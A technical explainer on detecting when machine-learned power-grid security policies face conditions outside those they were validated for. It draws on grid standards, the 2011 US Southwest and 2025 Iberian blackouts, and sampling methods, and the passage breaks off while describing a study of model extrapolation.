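# Knowing when a learned operating policy has left its studied envelope

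## What is a studied envelope, and what counts as leaving it?

An operating policy is a rule, learned from data or simulations, that turns a measured condition into an action or advice. Engineers use such policies where the full calculation takes too long to run live. They calculate answers for many conditions beforehand, and the policy relates the present condition to those. The policy's studied envelope is the set of conditions, disturbances and assumptions for which someone has checked its answers. A case outside that set is a departure. Most policies produce output in the same form for a departure as for any other case, so the person reading it cannot tell that a departure has occurred unless a separate check raises an alarm.

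Electric power grids are a good place to begin, because their operators have long relied on answers worked out in advance.

### Why operators study a grid in advance

*Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) defines a power system's security as its ability to withstand faults and unplanned losses of equipment without disturbing its customers. A contingency is one specific event of this kind, such as a short circuit on a particular line followed by the loss of that line. Lightning can't be prevented, so the usual standard is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements in service to keep supplying its consumers after losing any one of them.

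In practice, operators apply the rule to a list of contingencies. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid is in its normal state only if it would stay within its limits after any contingency on the operator's list. Operators leave out events they class as "out-of-range", partly because of their low probability. This sensibly shortens the list, but Sabot and colleagues point out that losses of several elements at once, though rarer than single losses, have caused a large share of past blackouts.

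*A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (Cremer and Strbac, 2019) separates two parts of surviving a contingency. Static security concerns whether any line is overloaded or any voltage is out of bounds once the grid has settled. Dynamic security concerns whether the grid reaches a settled state at all. Engineers test dynamic security with a time-domain simulation, which calculates step by step how the grid's state changes after the fault. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) describes the grid with two sets of equations, ẋ = f(x, g, a) and 0 = h(x, g, a). The variable x holds the quantities that evolve over time, such as the angles and speeds of the generators' rotors; g holds those that must satisfy the network's equations at every instant, such as voltages; and a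 holds the control settings. The simulation advances x by a small time step, solves the network equations again, and repeats.

The most important number from these simulations for what follows is the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last with the generators still staying in step. During a short circuit, the nearby generators cannot deliver their power, but their turbines keep driving them, so the rotors speed up. If protection equipment disconnects the faulted line soon enough, the rotors fall back into step with the rest of the grid. Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026) find the critical clearing time by bisection in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*. They try fault durations between 0.06 and 2.00 seconds, count a run as unstable once the rotors of any two generators have swung more than 180 degrees apart, and keep halving the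 interval until it is a hundredth of a second wide. This takes about eight simulations for one fault in one state of the grid.

Simulation can cover a long list of single outages for the grid's current state, but the computing time grows steeply with double outages and with all the states the grid might be in tomorrow. On a test grid of 73 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet), Sabot and colleagues needed about nine seconds of one processor core per run. They also cite a study of the French grid that simulated 1,980 contingencies in 9,870 states, almost 20 million runs, in 23 hours on 10,000 cores. That is roughly 23 core-hours per state, so a hundred cores could get through the list for the current state in about a quarter of an hour. Pairing the same 1,980 contingencies gives nearly two million combinations, or some 23,000 core-hours for a single state at the French study's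 pace. For a Europe-wide assessment, Panciatici (2013), in *HPC Online Security Assessment*, assumed 5,000 contingencies, 1,000 sampled conditions and 60 seconds per run, which comes to nine and a half years on one processor.

Checks that need less computation also take too long. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) covers 57,122 single and double outages without time-domain simulation, which still took about five hours on 384 cores, roughly twenty times the 15 minutes an operator may have. Processors have become faster since Panciatici's estimate, but *Graph-Based Dynamic Activity Prediction for Real-Time Power System Applications* (2026) still treats full simulation of every relevant contingency as prohibitive on large networks.

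European Commission rules require operators to run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, but to assess dynamic stability only at least once a year, using offline studies. Where the system would reach its stability limits before its steady-state limits, operators must reassess stability as soon as possible after a significant change. So even without machine learning, control rooms often rely on results calculated earlier for different conditions.

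### From simulations to a policy

Learned policies bring those offline answers closer to the live grid. The details differ from system to system, but the sequence is nearly always this one:

1. Engineers generate many operating conditions, from records of past operation and from synthetic variations on them.
2. They simulate each condition against each contingency and record the outcome, as "secure" or "insecure" or as a critical clearing time.
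3. They train a model on these labelled conditions, or simply store them as an archive.
4. They test the result on labelled conditions that they held back.
5. In operation, the policy takes the live measurements and returns an answer at once, from the trained model or from the stored cases most like the present one.

The European iTesla project built this at the scale of real transmission grids. *Modeling analysis and optimization for European network data merging* (2016) describes an offline platform that runs every week, explores possible states of the network with detailed simulations and finds the boundary between stable and unstable states. An online platform applies the resulting rules to the current network every day. In *Implementation of a massively parallel dynamic security assessment platform for large-scale grids*, Konstantelos and colleagues (2017) condensed the French results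 into decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests on measured quantities. In the workflow that Arowolo and colleagues call conventional, engineers train a separate classifier for every contingency on the list.

Cerar and colleagues look up similar stored states instead of training a classifier. Their method is a form of case-based reasoning, which Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe as solving a new problem by finding a similar past case and reusing it. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because a classifier's answers also depend on the past cases it was trained on, even though those cases are no longer visible.

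None of the five steps compares the live condition with the limits of the archive. The held-back conditions in step 4 usually come from the same source as the rest, so a score of 98% on that test applies only to conditions like those in the archive. Someone has to decide what the comparison should detect and then add it.

### Four ways out of the envelope

In an invented grid, a corridor of several parallel lines carries power from a windy region to a city. Engineers simulate the grid at 200 operating points, with 0 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) flowing across the corridor, wind power supplying 0 to 60% of demand, and all lines in service. At each point they simulate a short circuit on one corridor line, which the protection equipment clears in 100 milliseconds, and record whether the generators stay in step. They then train a policy on the 200 outcomes that takes corridor flow and wind share as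 inputs and returns "secure" or "insecure".

**An input can fall outside its studied range.** Suppose the corridor carries 1,200 MW one cold evening, but no studied point is above 1,000 MW. The policy is then extrapolating. Comparing each input with its studied minimum and maximum is enough to detect this.

**An unstudied combination.** On another day the flow is 950 MW and the wind share is 55%. Each value is within its studied range. Suppose the engineers drew their points from past operation, when strong wind never coincided with heavy flow, so no studied point has both a flow above 800 MW and a wind share above 40%. A range check would pass this case even though it lies in a region with no studied points. With two inputs, an engineer could see that gap on a plot. The Slovenian grid states that Cerar and colleagues match each have 11,452 measured values, not counting the switching data.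 With that many values, practically every live state is a new combination, so a detector needs some measure of how new it is.

**A changed topology.** Topology means which lines and other equipment are switched in. With one corridor line out for maintenance, a flow of 600 MW at 30% wind looks ordinary, and the two-input policy returns the same answer as it would with the line in service. But the remaining lines carry all of the flow and couple the generators less strongly. Arowolo and colleagues consider previously trained classifiers invalid after such a change. The control room records switch positions, so a detector can compare them with the studied ones if its designer included them.

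The system can leave the studied envelope through a change that the policy's inputs don't measure. For example, if someone alters a protection setting, a short circuit on the corridor might last 200 milliseconds instead of 100. At 700 MW and 20% wind, the critical clearing time is 150 milliseconds. The policy would get the same inputs as before and still answer "secure", but that answer would now be wrong because the short circuit lasts longer than the critical clearing time.

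The unmeasured change differs in kind from the others, and Arowolo and colleagues explain why. They write the true outcome as Y = L(X, Φ), where X is the measured state and Φ is the scenario, including the topology and the location and duration of the fault. A classifier trained under one fixed scenario learns only how Y depends on X. If Φ changes and X does not, the same X has two different correct answers, and no calculation on X alone can produce both. Arowolo and colleagues conclude that the error is then unbounded, and that nobody can locate the new boundary between secure and insecure without new samples or further causal assumptions. For the same reason, no detector that reads only flow and wind can distinguish last week from today.

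Small differences in protection can change the outcome of a failure. Sabot and colleagues let the opening time of circuit breakers vary between 70 and 90 milliseconds and allowed a 10% error in one kind of protection measurement. Among 4,329 simulated scenarios that affected customers, they flagged 834 in which such differences could alter the course of the failure. In 408 of those, the final consequences differed between runs. A deliberate change of setting can be much larger than these tolerances.

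"Not measured" means missing from the policy's inputs, and the information often exists elsewhere. For example, the European Commission provides for operators to tell their neighbours without delay about changed protection settings on the lines between them, but a policy that reads only flow and wind does not receive that notice. Information can also be lost between the meter and the policy. In the Slovenian data, a disconnected generator and one running in step with the grid at zero output both appear as zero power, although only the running machine helps to steady the grid. A fault missing from the contingency list also counts as not measured for any policy that gives its advice before the fault, because the measurements available then do not determine where lightning will strike.

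### Far, likely wrong, or never checked

Engineers who call a case "outside" may mean that it is far from every stored condition, by some measure of distance. They may also mean that the policy is likely to be wrong about it, or that it is not validated, meaning that nobody has compared the policy's answers with full simulation under these conditions. These properties often occur together, which is why people confuse them, but each can occur alone.

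A live case can be a long distance from the stored data even where the policy has been validated. Suppose that the 200 points leave a gap between 100 and 300 MW because the engineers expected no trouble there and ran their simulations elsewhere. They later check the gap with twenty extra simulations and find the policy right every time, but never add those runs to the archive. A live case at 200 MW is then far from the stored data, although the policy has been validated there and is very probably right.

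Take a case at 850 MW and 20% wind, right beside the line between secure and insecure. Stored points surround it closely, some labelled secure and others insecure. The engineers have tested this region thoroughly and know that the policy errs there in about three cases out of ten. The policy's answer is therefore quite likely to be wrong, even though the case is close to the data and the policy's performance there is known.

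Finally, the protection setting changes so that faults last 110 milliseconds instead of 100. The live case is 300 MW, very close to a studied point. The critical clearing time there is 400 milliseconds, so "secure" is still correct by a wide margin. But nobody has checked the policy under the new setting, so its validation has lapsed.

Cerar and colleagues found that distance from stored data does not always predict error. They ranked their estimates by distance to the nearest stored state and tested whether withholding the most distant ones would lower the average error of the rest. On a scale where 1.0 means no better than withholding at random and lower is better, distance scored 0.814 on data from ELES, the Slovenian transmission operator. On a synthetic 39-bus grid it scored 1.034, slightly worse than random. Their system has no distance limit, so it returns an estimate even for a state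 far from everything stored, as long as the same lines are switched in.

Strictly, a learned policy has left its studied envelope when it is applied to a case that nobody has validated. Study reports and maintenance logs record which cases have been validated, but a detector using live measurements can compute only a distance from those cases or an estimate of error. Either may be a decent substitute, but how good it is needs to be tested on each grid.

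### Counting alarms and answers

A system abstains when it refuses to answer a case, and its answer rate is the share of cases it answers. Referral means sending a case to full simulation or to a human because the fast answer is missing or alarming. Cerar and colleagues refer a grid state when any estimated critical clearing time falls below a threshold, or when any contingency has no estimate. Referrals therefore outnumber abstentions in most systems, and they take up the operator's time.

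For the alarm itself two rates matter. The miss rate is the share of departures that raise no alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases inside the envelope that raise one. Suppose that the invented grid's policy meets 1,000 live cases, and abstains whenever its detector raises an alarm:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Cases inside the envelope | 48 | 912 | 960 |

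The miss rate is 10 in 40, or 25%, and the false-alarm rate is 48 in 960, or 5%. The policy answers 922 of the 1,000 cases (92.2%), including 10 unnoticed departures. If 62 of those answers are "insecure" and go to full simulation along with the 78 alarms, the operator handles 140 referrals. Because departures are rare, 48 of the 78 alarms are false despite the low false-alarm rate, and an operator who sees that pattern for months may well stop taking the alarms seriously. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but raise the miss rate.

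Published figures for missed and false alarms often measure something other than how well a system detects departures from the envelope. In Cremer and Strbac's work, a "missed alarm" is an insecure condition that the classifier labels secure, which can happen deep inside the envelope. Cerar and colleagues count any referral of a state that turns out to be safe as a false alarm. At a threshold of 100 milliseconds, none of their Slovenian states was unsafe, but the system still referred 40.31% of them, every time because the archive lacked a comparable case. All of those referrals are false alarms by their definition, but they are correct as detections of departures because the system had no support for an answer.

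"Coverage" has three meanings in common use. Cerar and colleagues use it for the share of records that receive an estimate, which is an answer rate. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses it for how well the sampled points span the conditions that could occur. Sabot and colleagues use it in a similar way and quantify it. If N conditions, drawn in proportion to their likelihood, all turn out secure for some fault, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/N of all conditions are insecure for that fault. With 200 points, that limit is 1.5%. The third meaning comes from conformal methods, a family of statistical methods that return a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. Conformal coverage is the probability that this set contains the true outcome. Coverage can be high in one sense and low in another. For example,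 a policy that never abstains has an answer rate of 100%, even if its archive holds data from a single afternoon and so spans little of the operating space.

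## How do grid operators recognise a state nobody has studied?

Control rooms faced this problem long before anyone trained a policy. Their offline studies mostly reach operators in the form of operating limits.

### From a study to a limit

A system operating limit is a value, such as the megawatts on a corridor or the voltage at a substation, that operators must stay within to keep the grid inside its reliability criteria. The official North American definition, quoted in Order No. 817 from the US federal energy regulator (FERC, 2015), ties each value to "a specified system configuration". If exceeding a limit could make the grid unstable, split it or start a cascade of outages, the limit belongs to a stricter class called interconnection reliability operating limits.

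Engineers set a limit for the corridor in the invented grid by fixing the topology and the pattern of generation, then raising the flow in steps and simulating every contingency at each step. Suppose that with all lines in service and 20% wind, the generators stay in step up to 850 MW. The engineers subtract 50 MW for errors in the meters and the model, and give the control room a limit of 800 MW. They repeat the work with one line out and get 500 MW. The operator then needs only a short table of limits and a meter that shows the flow.

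The table is useful because it leaves out so much, but its figure of 800 MW holds only while all the lines are in service, the studied generators are running and controlling voltage as modelled, and protection clears a fault in 100 milliseconds. The figure also depends on how the engineers raised the flow. NERC's *Mapping Document Project 2014-03* (2014) describes one calculation of transfer capability in which engineers increase generation or cut load on the sending side, and do the opposite on the receiving side, until they reach a limit. Using different power stations on the sending side could have given a different figure. If two corridor lines are out on the same day, the table may have no entry.

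### The rule on unknown operating states

For several years, North American grid operators had an explicit rule for unstudied states. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's mandatory grid standards, which in the United States need FERC's approval. Its standard TOP-004-2, filed with FERC (NERC, 2008), defined an unknown operating state as "any state for which valid operating limits have not been determined". An operator who entered one was by definition in an emergency and had 30 minutes to bring the grid back within limits already proven reliable.

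That is nearly the definition of a departure from the studied envelope. The operator had to return to studied conditions even if there was no sign of physical trouble, with every line lightly loaded and every voltage normal. NERC put failure to do so within 30 minutes in the highest of its four levels of non-compliance.

However, the standard gave no method for noticing such a state. The evidence of compliance it required was logs, voice recordings or alarm printouts showing that an operator who had entered an unknown state got out in time. Operators who never realised they were in one would have had nothing to log. The word "valid" made recognition harder still. An operator with two lines out can easily see that the table has no entry for that case, but if there is an entry and a power station no longer controls voltage as the engineers modelled it, the listed limit still looks valid.

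### Why regular reassessment replaced it

In May 2014 a NERC drafting team proposed to retire the rule. The new standards would require operators to reassess the live grid every 30 minutes, so the team argued that operators "will always be operating to valid operating limits". On this reasoning, no state remains unknown if operators keep recalculating for whatever state the grid is in. The team also wanted to give operators more flexibility in how they responded.

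FERC approved the new standards in November 2015. It had objected to an earlier package in 2013, partly because that version did not require operators to plan and operate within all their system operating limits (SOLs). One reason it gave was that "operators do not always foresee the consequences of exceeding such SOLs". The revised package satisfied FERC on this point and on new limits that emerge during the day.

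The later version, NERC's *TOP-001-6*, spreads the old rule's job over several duties. A transmission operator must:

- ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least every 30 minutes;
- start its operating plan when monitoring or an assessment shows that the grid has exceeded a limit;
- stay outside an interconnection reliability operating limit no longer than the time set for that limit;
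- follow the most restrictive value where limits disagree.

None of its requirements makes the absence of a valid limit an emergency in itself.

The reliability coordinator, the body overseeing operators across a wider area, must write the methodology for setting the limits under a companion standard, FAC-011. The version that NERC quoted in 2014, FAC-011-2, requires a process for deciding which stability limits for multiple outages apply in the actual or expected conditions, and for changing them where necessary, so somebody still has to check whether an old limit fits the present grid.

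### Noticing that a state is new, or studying it again

Reassessment has a large practical advantage because it shows whether the present state is safe. Under the unknown-state rule, an operator could only leave a new state, even where a quick study would have shown it to be safe. The rule also worked best when operating states came in a manageable number of kinds. Almost every state in the Slovenian data is new in some respect, so an operator there who followed the rule literally would treat almost every state as an emergency. Someone has to decide how new a state must be for the rule to apply, because the standard never specified this.

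Even a fresh study can be wrong if its model is wrong. NERC's proposed definition of a real-time assessment covers load, generation, outages, exchanges with neighbours, equipment ratings and the "known" status of protection systems. If nobody knows that a protection setting has changed, engineers will repeat the error in every half-hourly study, even with up-to-date measurements. A separate proposed standard, MOD-033-1, would require planners to compare their steady-state and dynamic models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. Checking the dynamic model requires a local disturbance, so if none occurs in that period, planners would wait for the next one.

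The definition also does not specify the type of calculation. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that the usual tool, real-time contingency analysis, checks steady-state flows and transmission voltages after each contingency. An operator can therefore complete every assessment on time and still rely on a stability limit that engineers calculated months earlier.

The unknown-state rule can also lead to an earlier correction. Suppose a line in the invented grid trips at 14:01, a minute after an assessment. Under the unknown-state rule, an operator who noticed at once that no limit covered the new topology would have until 14:31 to be back in a studied state. With reassessment alone, the next study might not come until 14:30, and any correction would start after that. An operator would probably run a study as soon as the line tripped, but the half-hourly requirement does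 not guarantee it.

On balance, reassessment is the better way to handle changes that appear in the measurements, including a new topology, provided that the calculation covers the kind of failure the system is facing. It helps much less with changes the model leaves out. The old rule required operators to treat a missing answer as dangerous. NERC could have kept that requirement alongside reassessment, and it would still be useful when an assessment fails to run or gives results that nobody trusts.

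### Arizona and Southern California, September 2011

The unknown-state rule was in force on 8 September 2011, when the loss of one 500-kilovolt line in Arizona led within eleven minutes to a blackout for about 2.7 million customers. The N-1 rule is meant to prevent the loss of a single line from causing such a blackout. FERC and NERC staff investigated jointly and published their findings in 2012.

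Operators' next-day studies did not adequately represent equipment below 100 kV, and some used outdated models of neighbouring networks. When the big line tripped, its power shifted onto lower-voltage paths, where transformers overloaded and their protection disconnected them. The limits had been calculated on the mistaken assumption that those paths hardly mattered.

Contingency software at the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in south-eastern California, was already showing that the loss of one transformer would overload its neighbour enough to trip it. The operator was not watching the display and took no action. The unknown-state rule did not help, because it depended on operators realising that their limits no longer held.

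The inquiry recommended closer monitoring of equipment below 100 kV, and its recommendations also influenced the new definitions of next-day and real-time analysis. NERC argued that existing procedures would bring the important low-voltage equipment to operators' attention. FERC still ordered NERC to add a monitoring requirement for transmission operators, which is now in *TOP-001-6*. The requirement applies to the smaller facilities that the operator itself identifies as necessary, so an operator can still leave out a transformer it wrongly considers unimportant.

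### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a 49-member expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind in Europe, with generators disconnecting one after another while the voltage rose.

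The mechanism involves reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha write this as ΔQ = κΔP, where ΔP and ΔQ are the sizes of the changes in a plant's output and reactive power, and κ is about 0.203 at a power factor of 0.98. In the last minute before the cascade, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, which at that power factor removed some 100 megavars of absorption while the voltage was climbing. A plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, and the resulting rise in voltage could trip others.

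Several assumptions failed together, the most basic being that generators would behave as the rules required. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, said when it announced its own inquiry that its daily calculations always assumed every plant met its obligations. But the expert panel found that some conventional generators did not deliver the required reactive power for the required 75% of the time, and that many generators' protection settings departed from the rules or from what the grid needed (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report*, accompanying slides, 2026). According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants had overvoltage thresholds below the permitted values, and some tripped without any delay.

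The voltage limit was also a weak guide. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so an operator could stay within the limit and have no margin left. A plant could even trip while the network was below the limit, because its protection may measure voltage behind its own transformer. Just before the first large trip, near Granada, the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter 420 kV limit that applies elsewhere in Europe.

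The timeline below draws mainly on Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). The Granada entry comes from the panel's report, as cited by Albustami and Taha.

| Time | Event | Voltage on the 400 kV network |
|---|---|---|
| 11:04–11:09 | Two railway transformers near Zaragoza trip | Rises about 30 kV at some substations, within limits |
| 12:03 | Oscillation at 0.6 cycles per second lasts almost five minutes | Swings between 375 and 410 kV |
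| 12:19 | Slower oscillation, at 0.2 cycles per second | Swings between 375 and 412 kV |
| 12:30 | Exchanges with neighbours are changing | Rising, but within the 375–435 kV range |
| 12:32:57 | Plant near Granada trips, removing 355 MW | 417.9 kV nearby just before the trip |
| 12:33:24 | Collapse | |

So there were signals, but none crossed a limit. Red Eléctrica describes the railway transformers as a possible prelude to what happened later, yet concludes that nothing significant occurred before noon and that at 12:00 there was no sign of what was coming. It is an interested party, but the contradiction is probably honest, because two small transformers tripping while the voltage is in range looks trivial unless somebody asks why the protection operated.

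The oscillations were easier to notice. During the first, the damping of the slower 0.2 Hz mode, a measure of how quickly the swings die away, fell from 20% to 5%. Following an agreed procedure, operators switched in more lines, reduced exports and changed the control mode of the direct-current link to France. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. These steps calmed the oscillations but left the grid more prone to high voltage. According to the panel's chapter on incident classification, which a Spanish blog reproduced as *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), none of the oscillations before the blackout met an official incident criterion. Even the final overvoltage in Spain did not count as a voltage violation, because it lasted 16 seconds and the criterion requires more than 30.

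The operators noticed that they were losing room for manoeuvre. To help control the voltage, they decided to start another conventional plant in the south, choosing a gas plant that could start in an hour and a half and reach its minimum output at 14:00. The grid collapsed long before then. Red Eléctrica later described the state after the oscillations as "significantly different from the initial conditions". A rule like the old North American one might have led the operators to treat that difference as more urgent at 12:22, but it is hard to say which proven state they could have returned to in the eleven minutes before the collapse.

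After the second oscillation, demand as seen from the transmission network rose unexpectedly by about 845 MW. Red Eléctrica later traced nearly 700 MW of this to small generators, each below 1 MW, whose output it could not observe. These generators had disconnected or reduced their output, so the distribution networks drew more from the transmission grid.

One sign of an unusual state was available the day before the Iberian blackout. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, as reported in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, fewer synchronous plants (conventional plants that can regulate voltage) were connected than on any day since the start of the year. A range check on that count would have flagged the day as unusual, although a four-month low is weak evidence of danger. Checks on renewable output would not have flagged it,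 because solar and wind were within their normal range for the season.

Red Eléctrica argues that the combination of causes went beyond the N-1 criterion. That is true of the whole sequence, but the first large disconnection was a single transformer, the kind of loss that N-1 studies cover. The studies would also have had to predict how the other plants would respond, which required the plants' real protection settings.

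Albustami and Taha built an assessment that calculates, for each possible event, the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short time in which that relay could act, and predicts which plants would trip next. Where a plant's settings or measurements are uncertain, it uses upper and lower bounds. If those bounds are too wide to establish that the plant is safe, it abstains and reports that the data are insufficient. In simulations of four benchmark grids and a 2,000-bus system, the method flagged every event that caused a further trip within that time, and never declared a plant safe that then tripped. Albustami and Taha designed the 2,000-bus case to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, so the result shows that the method can catch a failure people now understand, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would catch an unfamiliar one.

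The description "first of its kind" needs some qualification, because Power Magazine reports that the panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. The panel amended two recommendations from the 2024 case, one of them to add indicators that reveal a weakened grid before an incident begins.

### What operators can draw on that a learned policy cannot

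A learned policy receives a fixed list of inputs, whereas operators in a control room also hear about things nobody thought to list. While the Spanish operators were arranging extra plants, another control centre told them that a nuclear power station was oscillating strongly and might trip, so they asked for a further gas plant to be made ready. *TOP-001-6* requires operators to warn their neighbours of anything that could result in an emergency and to report significant outages of their own monitoring and assessment tools.

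People can also follow up an oddity that violates no limit. The voltages at 11:09 on 28 April would have passed a policy's checks, but an engineer could have phoned the railway company to ask at what voltage its transformers had tripped. The panel wants grid companies to do this kind of follow-up routinely, by checking after any unexpected generator trip in normal operation and verifying protection settings. Such checks can uncover a change in the part of the scenario that the policy's inputs don't measure. In South Australia in 2016, for instance, the operator learned about a protection setting on wind farms only from a blackout.

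An organisation can record the assumptions behind an operating limit and ask the engineers who calculated it whether those assumptions still hold. A trained model usually comes without such a record. Engineers could add one that lists the studied topologies, protection settings and generator behaviour in a form that software can compare with the live grid. People would still have to keep it up to date, and they are slow compared with a grid failure. Only 27 seconds passed between the trip near Granada and the collapse.

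## How is the envelope built, and what happens to a model's answers outside it?

A learned policy's envelope starts with the conditions that engineers choose to simulate. They can't simulate every possible condition, and each way of choosing leaves a different kind of gap.

### Choosing what to simulate

The grid's own records are the obvious source of training examples. Recorded states combine load, wind and generation realistically because they actually occurred. But nearly all of them are secure, and a classifier needs examples of both secure and insecure states. Engineers can extend the records by fitting a joint probability distribution to them and drawing new conditions from it. Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac (2023), in *Split-based sequential sampling for realtime security assessment*, object that the new conditions follow the same pattern as the old ones, so extreme states stay rare. In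 the invented grid's records, strong wind never coincided with heavy flow, so this method would rarely produce the two together.

Random sampling depends less on the past. A common version, Latin hypercube sampling, cuts each quantity's range into as many slices as there are samples and uses every slice once. Engineers may also vary a few overall factors. *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment* (2026), with 20,000 scenarios on a 9-bus grid, spreads one scaling factor for load and another for generation almost evenly over their ranges. This covers each factor well separately, but it is weak evidence that the scenarios cover combinations of individual loads and generators.

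To fill the gaps, Bugaje and colleagues look for a wide gap between neighbouring samples in one quantity, then solve an optimisation problem to find a physically feasible condition inside it. On a 68-bus grid, the convex hull of the resulting samples (the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all) had 37.5% more volume than that of random samples. They rejected a measure based on distances between samples because near and far points become hard to tell apart when there are many quantities, and the measure gave almost the same value for very different sets of samples.

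A convex hull can contain unstudied regions. If the invented grid's samples reach every corner except the one with flow above 800 MW and wind above 40%, the hull cuts across that corner in a straight line. A case at 850 MW and 50% wind is then inside the hull, even though that corner contains no studied points.

Most methods also discard conditions that break voltage, line or generator limits. This saves a lot of computing, but a real grid in trouble can break those limits. For example, in *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) excluded from their stability data every condition in which any voltage was below 90.5% of nominal before the fault. A grid where a voltage has already sagged to 89% is outside that envelope, though its operator would badly want an answer.

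### Searching near the boundary

A classifier learns most from operating conditions near the boundary between secure and insecure, but these are scarce. Conditions deep inside the secure region add little, because their neighbours are secure too. In *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018) checked every combination of generator outputs on a 14-bus grid in 1 MW steps, for one pattern of load. Of roughly 2.5 million points, 1,457 (0.06%) were near the boundary.

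The toolbox that Giraud and colleagues published in 2025 searches for such points. It counts a condition as secure if it respects all operating limits and if the swings after a small disturbance die away fast enough. For a swing that decays at rate −σ and oscillates at angular frequency ω, the damping ratio is ζ = −σ/√(σ² + ω²), and the slowest-decaying swing must reach 3%. The target is the band from 2.75% to 3.25%. The method works as follows:

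1. **Tighten the ranges.** An optimisation finds the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take within the grid's limits.
2. **Cut away impossible regions.** The program picks a random point x̂ and finds the closest point x\* that satisfies a simplified, looser version of the limits. If the two differ, it discards every x for which (x\* − x̂)ᵀ(x − x\*) < 0. The cut is safe because the simplified version admits every condition that the real limits admit, and its region has no dents, so all of it lies on the other side of the cut.
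3. **Choose starting points.** The program draws 4,000 points from what remains, moves infeasible ones to the nearest feasible condition, and calculates the damping of each.
4. **Walk to the boundary.** From each starting point it changes the generators' outputs in the direction that brings the damping closest to 3%, with smaller steps as it gets nearer. Once inside the band, it explores in 1 MW steps and stores what it finds.
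5. **Check again.** It repairs stored points that break a limit and recalculates their damping.

In the band were 85% of the resulting samples on the 39-bus grid and 79% on the 162-bus grid, compared with only about 3% under Latin hypercube sampling. Giraud and colleagues then trained small decision trees on 10,000-point datasets from three methods and scored the trees by F1, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. TP counts secure conditions labelled secure, FP counts insecure conditions labelled secure, and FN counts secure conditions labelled insecure.

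| Grid | Training samples | F1 on uniform samples | F1 next to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | Uniform (Latin hypercube) | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 39-bus | Drawn around known boundary points | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 39-bus | Toolbox | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 162-bus | Uniform (Latin hypercube) | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 162-bus | Drawn around known boundary points | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 162-bus | Toolbox | 0.99 | 0.72 |

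On the 162-bus grid, the tree trained on uniform samples scored 0.98 on held-back samples of the same kind and 0.42 close to the boundary. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on a set that is half secure. An engineer could not have predicted the drop from the 0.98 score. The toolbox has an advantage in the last column because it also generated those test points, but its trees did well on uniform samples too. The toolbox missed part of the boundary in some directions, and the study covered only small disturbances, with no faults or line losses.

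Boundary sampling leaves few stored points deep in the secure region, so a detector that measures distance to the nearest stored point would tend to raise alarms there, where the policy is most likely to be right. An engineer who wants to use distance as a warning therefore needs to know how the archive was sampled, and may have to add points that the classifier doesn't need.

### Why no archive can hold every state

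If 20 quantities, such as the outputs of ten generators and the loads of ten towns, can each take only ten levels, there are 10²⁰ possible states. At 0.2 seconds per simulation, the average that Arowolo and colleagues use for a 68-bus grid, simulating one contingency in every state would take 630 billion years on one processor core, or 630,000 years on a million cores. An archive of 10,000 states would contain one in every ten quadrillion of the possible states.

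Using coarser levels helps only when there are few quantities. With 20 quantities, each either "high" or "low", there are about a million states, which one core could simulate in 58 hours. But a real grid has far more quantities, and 100 of them at two levels make about 10³⁰ states. On the 162-bus grid, Thams and colleagues count 7 × 10²⁹ combinations of generator output in 1 MW steps, again for a single pattern of load.

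Each network topology needs its own set of operating states and contingencies, and a network of 200 lines has 20,101 topologies with at most two lines out.

The calculation rules out complete coverage, but a policy can be useful without it. Many of those states will never occur, and if the outcome changes smoothly with load and generation, a model can interpolate between samples. How well this works depends on what has changed.

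### More load, or a missing line

In *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation*, Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer (2025) of Delft University of Technology compared a gradual change with an abrupt one, using a neural network that replaces the time-domain simulation. The network takes the grid's condition just after a disturbance and returns the path of every generator over the next two seconds. One part of the network turns the starting condition into a set of coefficients, and another turns the time into a set of basic curves. The network then multiplies the coefficients by the curves and adds the products to get the answer.

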